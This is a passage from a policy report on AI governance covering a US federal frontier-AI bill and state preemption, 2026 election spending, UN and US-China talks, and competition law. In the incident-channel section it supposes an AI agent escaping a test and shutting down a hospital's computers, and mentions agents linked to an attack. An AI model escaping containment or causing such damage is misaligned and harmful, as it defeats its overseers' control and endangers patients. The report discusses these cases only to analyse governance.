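The government's strongest power would be the emergency order. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding each time. A company could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

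This would give one presidential appointee more direct control over frontier models than anyone in the US government has now. But the bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They would have to explain their reasons in writing and notify Congress within three days. Officials could still exclude a supplier on other grounds, as the Department of Defense did with Anthropic.

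### What Section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reports, and publishing information about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still apply general laws, regulate people and companies that use AI, protect minors, and decide which AI systems their agencies buy.

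The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. It might cover obligations that go beyond existing ones, or only those that states create after the federal law takes effect. SB 53 might survive under the second reading. The sponsors' summary suggests the first, broader reading, but a judge would start with the text.

The section also covers more developers than the rest of the bill, because its definition of an AI developer includes anyone who builds or owns a model of any size. A state therefore couldn't require a developer whose models fall below 10²⁶ operations to report a catastrophic incident, even though the federal law wouldn't require that report.

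The ban on state rules would start at once, but a market for verifiers would take years to develop, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write licensing rules. Even if the department licensed the first verifier the day it finished, very large developers would have another year to hire one, which puts their deadline about 18 months after the law passed. ARI also objects that the ban has no end date. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which broadly supports the bill, wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready, according to statements published by Capitol Releases.

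### The change to a federal floor

On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that would change the ban to "floor" preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. For example, if the federal deadline for incident reports were 72 hours, the original bill would cancel every state deadline for the same reports. A federal floor would cancel California's 15-day deadline but let a state require reports within 24 hours.

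Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents in which someone died. That law would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents, so it's unclear whether it would protect people more. Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of November, so it was still unknown what test the bill would use to compare laws and who would apply it.

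The new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In September he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

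Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They would still normally need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump. A federal floor would therefore need either substantial Republican support or the president's consent.

### The case for one standard

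Companies argue that one national rule is cheaper to follow than many state rules, especially if they conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can keep for that purpose. He warned that such costs fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

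CCIA has also estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, assumed that businesses would adopt AI faster without state laws, become more productive and pay more tax. If federal taxes take about 17% of national income, that much revenue implies

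$561 billion / 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion

of extra income over the period. This is possible, but it depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. If the true effect were half as large, the total saving would fall to about $320 billion, and if there were no effect, it would be about $39 billion. A saving in the federal budget also doesn't count any harm that the state laws would have prevented.

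The estimate is also of little use for judging the frontier laws. CCIA counted 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, and most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would displace only a few state laws, whose main duties apply to companies with large revenues, so it would save far less than the full amount.

The three state laws are similar enough that a frontier developer could often meet all of them by following the strictest. Developers may still prefer a federal law because it would prevent stricter state laws later. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The Democratic representative Sam Liccardo said that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits. A company that supports national regulation may therefore want more rules than it has now or fewer, depending on how strict the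 federal rules would be and whether states could add to them.

There is also a democratic argument for a national law. A model sold across the country has to meet California's rules, but people in Texas can't vote for California's legislature. A national law would come from Congress, which represents people in every state.

Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide a federal law. He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That weakens the case for frontier laws like the one he proposed, at least once a good federal law exists. Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, so that few states would need to go further.

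### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives also tried to influence who would write the law, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks focused on AI policy, and both got much of their money from people in the industry. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

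| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

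Leading the Future's success rate was 85% and Public First's was 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. In competitive races, the cryptocurrency and AI industries did much worse. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that their side lost nine of the first 12 such races with a result. The industries spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns in these races and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These totals combine the two industries, so they don't show the results of AI spending alone.

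The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act in the state assembly, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June despite his side's higher spending, which makes it hard to conclude that money decided the race. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

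UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina backing the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First, on the other side, helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 AI Act, to the House.

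In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. Because the first question combined AI with data centres, the 56% may include people who were angry about a local data centre's electricity use but had no opinion about safety audits. Neither result shows whether voters wanted states or Congress to write the rules.

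### What the money can and cannot show

A political committee's win-loss record is a poor measure of its influence. Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, so many Republicans backed by the AI industry would probably have lost whoever funded them. A committee that supports likely winners will have a good record even if its money changes no votes. Researchers would need to compare similar races with and without the money, which is hard because committees choose their races for reasons that also affect the result.

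The money may matter more between elections. A donation to a safe candidate can buy goodwill with someone who will later vote on preemption. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to propose an AI bill at all, which election results wouldn't show. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, believes Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers in this way. The 2026 totals alone can't confirm her claim, but researchers could test it by checking whether legislators in districts Leading the Future targeted sponsored fewer AI bills afterwards.

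The public records may also be incomplete. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Lobbying on individual bills has had mixed results. The trade group CCIA opposed Connecticut's broad AI law, SB 5, and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. Utah's bill died after the White House letter, and the timing suggests that the letter mattered, though Utah's senators may have had other objections. The White House was also pressing legislators from the president's own party, so the two cases don't show how much influence companies have on their own.

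### The four questions

Elected legislators write the state laws, while developers write most of the safety frameworks that those laws make binding. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

Developers mostly check their own compliance and report incidents to state agencies. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and the federal bill would add licensed verifiers.

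State attorneys general can seek fines. The FRONTIER Act would also let them enforce its reporting and audit rules, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model.

State legislatures can amend their laws, and voters in all three states elect the legislature, the governor and the attorney general. Congress can override state laws, and Americans in other states can influence the rules through their members of Congress. People outside the United States have no vote on state or federal rules.

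## The United Nations and talks between states

The United Nations is the only organisation in which nearly every government has a say on AI. Its General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, has set up a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, but neither can make binding rules. The United States and China, which by the estimates given earlier host about 82% of the world's AI compute, have begun their own talks. Supporters of talks between a few states often argue that a body with many members can't act quickly or decisively.

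### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly decided in September 2024 to create both bodies and settled their terms 11 months later, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments or employers. The resolution set out three steps for choosing them:

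1. The UN Secretary-General issues an open call, and candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.
2. He recommends 40 people, balancing expertise, region and gender, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation.
3. The Assembly appoints them.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Under the nationality limit, Americans can hold at most 5% of the seats, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two Americans among the nominees.

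The panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It could report that a certain safeguard often fails, for example, but could not tell governments to ban models that rely on it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar restriction. Its reports have given negotiators a shared set of facts, though governments have often done less than those facts seemed to warrant. Companies hold much of the evidence about their strongest AI models, and the resolution gives the AI panel no right to see it.

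The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet for up to two days a year. The resolution scheduled the first session for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. The resolution required no other outcome from the Geneva session. In 2027 the Co-Chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas". The Assembly will then review the wider agreement on digital technology that led to both bodies, and may decide whether to keep them.

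Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described only the Assembly's earlier commitments as non-military. In the United Nations' July draft, negotiators also limited the panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, and the Assembly kept that wording. Governments therefore can't use either body to discuss the autonomous weapons that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about.

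### The American objection

The UN General Assembly's records show that it adopted the terms without a vote in August 2025. It voted on the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, according to Minkara, a profile published by the UN's information centre in Washington. The Associated Press reported that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

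The panel can't dictate anything, so the objection is hard to accept as a description of it. The objection makes more sense as a worry that other governments could more easily demand a treaty if a scientific body agreed on the dangers. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

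President Trump repeated the point in November 2026 at a summit China hosted in Shenzhen for APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He usually argues that international rules could hold the country back in its race with China. The day before, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

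### Company heads among the diplomats

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. The Council's rules let it invite people it considers competent to give it information, but these guests can't vote or propose resolutions. Heads of AI companies have also sat with national leaders at a summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. They had no formal power there either, because only the member governments decide on the group's statements, which aren't binding.

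Although Altman and Amodei had no vote on the Security Council, their invitation let them describe the risks, and by implication the sensible remedies, directly to diplomats who might one day regulate their companies. Most UN member states aren't among the Council's 15 members and had no vote there either.

The Security Council is the only UN body that could compel states to regulate AI. It can adopt decisions that bind every member, and in 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could, in principle, require every state to license its frontier AI developers. But the United States and China are both permanent members, and either could veto it.

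### Volker Türk's warning

In a speech in Geneva on 19 November 2026, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, said that "a handful of men" still controlled much of the world's AI computing power, data and infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*. He said that five technology companies owned more than 70% of computing capacity, which he called a glaring democratic deficit. The figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for the hyperscalers. Türk compared the situation to medieval rule by a select few, with virtually no checks and no accountability.

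Türk asked about the risk of a catastrophe, "who decides what chances we take?" He wants regulation centred on human rights, and noted that even a bottle of milk must pass tests before it reaches a shop. In September he had told the UN Human Rights Council that, without binding rules and independent checks, frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to Key4biz's *ONU*.

Türk's speech overstates the lack of checks. The European Commission can fine a developer, American states can enforce safety frameworks, and a judge in California overturned measures against Anthropic. His description is more accurate for someone in Kenya or Peru, whose government has little influence over any of these bodies. The five owners he counted also don't include OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide much about how models behave. Türk can investigate and criticise, but he can't give orders to companies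 or governments. He has written to frontier developers asking them to introduce effective safeguards.

### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first round took place in September, during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led that round.

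Later that month the two presidents met in Washington and formally announced the dialogue, along with a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' accounts differ mainly in wording. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two statements, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives China's reply on the name.

| | China's account | The American account |
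|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | The same, for "SI", or super intelligence |
| Dialogue | The China-US AI Dialogue, on risks and benefits | The U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, on the same subjects |
| Next exchange | In November | By November |
| Terminology | China "respects the US side's wording" | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |

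Neither government explained what counts as an incident, what information it would share or when the channel would open. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff the channel on each side.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which could count as the November exchange. On 10 November Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that a separate round was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it went ahead.

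The results from Shenzhen were also vague. China promised more cooperation on AI in its statement, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", even though he had denounced global regulation a day earlier. He gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

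Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or which decisions it covers, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. Though unwritten, the new understanding covers military AI, which the UN panel and Dialogue can't address.

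### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down the computers of a Chinese hospital. China might take it for a deliberate attack. For the channel to prevent that, four things would have to happen:

1. The company notices the escape and traces the damage to its own agent.
2. It tells the American government.
3. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
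4. They contact Chinese officials, who have to believe them.

The first two steps could easily be the slowest. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had disclosed it, and Anthropic took months to disclose its earliest incident. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). They would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff to the work.

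The United States has no such federal requirement for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would create one, but it has stalled in Congress, and passing it may matter more to the channel than another summit would. The fourth step also requires some trust, because a government that had ordered an attack might call it an accident, and the channel gives neither side a right to inspect the other's evidence.

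In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The talks would then move from how the governments warn each other about accidents to how they prevent them, but each government would also have to impose rules on companies it wants to win the AI race.

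### Smaller groups and China's proposed organisation

On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect AI technology and its supply chains. The partners are Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The signatories plan joint work on AI security, but the declaration mainly concerns keeping valuable technology from adversaries. The signatories do not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC, although the whole chip industry depends on those two companies.

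etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI. Later that month, China agreed to set up a bilateral AI dialogue with Australia, which had just signed the declaration (UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*).

In 2025, China proposed a broader alternative, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). When China hosted the summit a year later, Xi called for deeper cooperation on AI without giving details.

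A new organisation could help countries that have little AI capacity and distrust American companies. Its value as a regulator would depend on details missing from Xi's description, such as how members would vote and whether inspectors could examine Chinese developers. The United States is very unlikely to join while it rejects international regulation of AI. Without US membership, the organisation would have no authority in the country that hosts most of the world's AI compute.

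### Whether wide membership costs effectiveness

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect large groups to agree on less. Imagine that each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposed rule. Two governments would both accept it with a probability of

0.95² ≈ 0.90,

while all 193 would accept it with a probability of

0.95¹⁹³ ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000. Real governments influence one another and trade concessions, so their chances are better than this. But a body that seeks consensus still has to weaken a text until the most reluctant member will accept it.

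A majority vote avoids that problem, and the Assembly used one to appoint its panel over American opposition. But an outvoted state may ignore the result.

| Forum | What it can compel | How quickly it has acted | Whether the main host states take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Nothing | Almost 17 months from the decision to create the panel to the start of its members' term | China supports them; the United States voted against the panel's members |
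| UN Security Council | Any state, unless a permanent member uses its veto | It can act within days in a crisis but has made no binding rules on AI | Both, with vetoes |
| G7 | Nothing | It can issue a statement at each summit | The United States but not China |
| US-China dialogue | Nothing so far | Four months from agreeing to talk to agreeing on an incident channel | Both |
| China's proposed organisation | Unclear | China proposed it in 2025 | China; the United States is unlikely to join |

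Wide membership seems to slow talks down, but it explains much less about why they haven't produced binding rules, since a dialogue with only two members hasn't produced one either. The obstacle in both cases is that the United States and China don't want anyone else to limit their developers.

Nuclear testing is a useful comparison. In July 1963, after years of unsuccessful talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree on a limited treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other states joined, but France and China stayed out and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. In 1996 the General Assembly adopted a ban on all nuclear tests by 158 votes to three. That treaty has never taken effect, because it needs ratification by 44 named states and several of them, including the United States and China, have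 blocked it by not ratifying.

### Agreement among a few, or a vote for all

The case for starting with a few states is mainly practical. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and no large data centre to inspect, so their signatures wouldn't reduce the danger much. Two governments can also share sensitive information more safely than 193 can. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he did this, an agreement would depend even more on the consent of the United States.

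The two countries may still be able to agree on little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, VOA reported. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China protested.

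Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong in early December rejected calls from Amodei and Altman to slow AI development but favoured working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. An agreement on reporting accidents therefore looks much more achievable than one on the pace of development.

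Supporters of inclusive bodies can answer that two governments will mostly protect their own interests. A deal to keep the strongest models from terrorists could be good for everyone, but it could also deny those models to African and Latin American governments that need to defend their hospitals and banks. Countries without frontier developers would live with the consequences of an accident and have no say in how much risk was acceptable. And if a two-country agreement became strict, a developer might move to a third country that had never accepted it.

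UN membership doesn't guarantee that people are represented. India, with over 1.4 billion people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as Tuvalu, with about 10,000, and many of the governments voting were never freely elected. Some proposals would have states jointly own an AI project rather than only vote on rules.

A small agreement can also grow into a universal one. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, but eventually every UN member joined. The treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and a fund later helped poorer members comply. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind them all. The United States supported the treaty, and companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals. Frontier AI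 has no obvious substitute, and the United States, its leading host, opposes global rules, so a small AI agreement may well stay small.

### The four questions

Governments wrote the terms of the UN bodies, independent experts write the panel's reports, and the Co-Chairs write the Dialogue's summaries. Officials appointed by the two countries' leaders negotiate the US-China arrangements, largely in private.

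The panel can assess published evidence but can't inspect a developer. Under the incident channel, each government would rely on what its own companies told it and decide what to pass on.

Only the Security Council could compel a state to act, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Neither government has accepted a penalty for failing to report an incident to the other.

The General Assembly can change or end the panel and the Dialogue, and replace the panel's members when their term expires in February 2029. Either president could abandon the bilateral talks at any time. American voters can eventually elect a president with a different policy, but Chinese citizens have no comparable vote. People in other countries can only press their own governments to object.

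## Competition law and publicly owned computing

The treaties, laws and company policies described so far mostly try to change what AI companies do. Governments can also try to change who owns or controls the chips, data centres and models. They can use competition law to stop companies from buying up or shutting out rivals, or they can pay for computing capacity that doesn't belong to a hyperscaler.

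### What competition law can and cannot do

Competition authorities, sometimes with a court's help, can block a merger or attach conditions to it. They can order a dominant company to let others use its services or connect to them. They can also forbid terms that shut out rivals, such as a clause that stops a customer from buying elsewhere.

Competition authorities have already scrutinised two of Nvidia's acquisitions. Nvidia gave up its purchase of the British chip designer Arm in 2022, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block it. Two years later it agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software helps businesses divide work among their AI chips. The deal fell below the EU's usual revenue threshold, but Italy's competition authority asked the European Commission to examine it, according to Profit's *Nvidia’s $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny*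 (2024). The Commission warned that the purchase threatened competition, then approved it without conditions in December 2024.

All these powers are meant to address market dominance, so they are poor tools for safety. An authority could order a cloud company to rent chips to a small developer, but it couldn't make either of them test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Breaking up a company wouldn't give the public a vote either. Its successors could keep the same terms of service, and people who aren't customers would have no more influence than before.

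Competition law can hinder safety efforts. In his September essay, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and a competition authority might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. A legislature could remove that risk by ordering the delay or by exempting such agreements from competition law.

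### The American study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC began to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. It used its power to demand non-public documents without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

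The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers. In return they got large ownership stakes, some rights to share revenue, and certain rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers also got large amounts of discounted computing power, and they promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' clouds, so some of the investment came back to the investors as revenue.

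According to the FTC, these terms could affect competition in three ways:

- **Access to chips and engineers.** A cloud company might limit the computing power available to its partner or to other developers. An employee of one complained internally that a few large customers were getting steep discounts on scarce chips and hoarding them.
- **The cost of leaving.** Several of the agreements restricted the developer's dealings with other companies. Moving a model to another company's specialised chips can also take a long time.
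- **Sensitive information.** The cloud companies could see models, development methods, confidential chip plans, and figures on customers and revenue. One called this a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need.

The third concern is that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also build their own models, could use what they learn from a partner to compete with it. One company wrote in an internal document that if it waited for its own models to mature, it might miss the chance to learn how to refine such systems.

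The staff described risks without claiming to have proved harm or judging whether anyone had broken the law. Three partnerships were too few for a full economic analysis. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's head, partly dissented, stressing in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that AI could be "a driving force for innovation". That August, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the study's significance uncertain under the new administration.

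The study is still good evidence of what a chip owner can obtain from a developer that badly needs chips, though some of the terms may matter less now that OpenAI and Anthropic have more suppliers.

### Cloud inquiries in Britain and the EU

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began formally investigating cloud services in October 2023. Its inquiry group reported in July 2025 that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the British market and that customers very rarely switched, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026).

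Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, describes several reasons why switching cloud providers is hard. Providers design their services differently, so a customer has to rebuild software and retrain staff before it can move. Microsoft charges more for its business software when customers run it on a rival's cloud. Providers also charge "egress fees" for taking data out. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost $50,000. Abolishing the fee would help, but rebuilding and retraining would often cost much more.

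The inquiry group in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would have let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose not to pursue this and accepted voluntary changes to egress fees and to how well the clouds work together. But it decided to investigate Microsoft's business software. That inquiry was due to start in May and last nine months, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026).

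The CMA's board had promised to review the voluntary changes after six months. On 16 October it said AWS and Microsoft could do more, and kept a full cloud investigation under consideration, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). Three years after the earlier investigation began, the CMA had imposed no binding rule on either company.

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers. AWS and Microsoft's Azure don't meet the act's numerical thresholds, but the European Commission can designate a service after an investigation. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that it should designate both (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It found that customers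 were locked in, and that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when businesses chose a cloud.

Two people familiar with the matter said on 30 November a final decision was due within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The existing duties limit how far a gatekeeper can favour its own services and require it to let customers move their data. AWS and Azure would also face new conditions, which the sources didn't describe. AWS said European competition was healthy, and Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google Cloud's growth.

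The companies would have six months to comply. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Commission has fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million under the act. Google's fine is about $1 billion, or 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. An order to change a product may therefore matter more to these companies than a fine.

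Easier switching would weaken private governance somewhat, though not where the three largest clouds all set the same condition.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts over three million open-weight models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The two companies mostly don't compete, so the purchase would hardly raise Nvidia's share of any one market. The concern is that Nvidia could use Hugging Face, where developers find models, to steer those developers towards its chips.

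Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. But Nvidia could keep those promises and still make models run best on its own products. Rival chip designers also use the site to test and tune their hardware, and may be less willing to do so once a competitor owns it. Nvidia could probably go back on Huang's promises later, but a merger authority could turn them into binding conditions and appoint someone to monitor them.

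The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two sources cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department is also continuing a wider investigation, begun under President Biden, into Nvidia's sales practices and its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Authorities routinely ask questions about large mergers, so the questions about Hugging Face don't mean the department will sue. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027.

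### OpenAI's decision on Cursor

Cursor is a popular tool for writing software with AI models from several developers. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which already owned OpenAI's competitor xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company. Two weeks later OpenAI announced plans to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and said it would not supply new ones in the meantime.

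OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company didn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke those terms by using OpenAI's output to train its own models. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI also said it had a greater responsibility to control how customers used Astra.

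OpenAI may have meant all of this, but it also sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor, so it had a commercial reason to cut Cursor off as well. An outsider can't easily tell whether that or the concern about misuse mattered more, and nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the decision.

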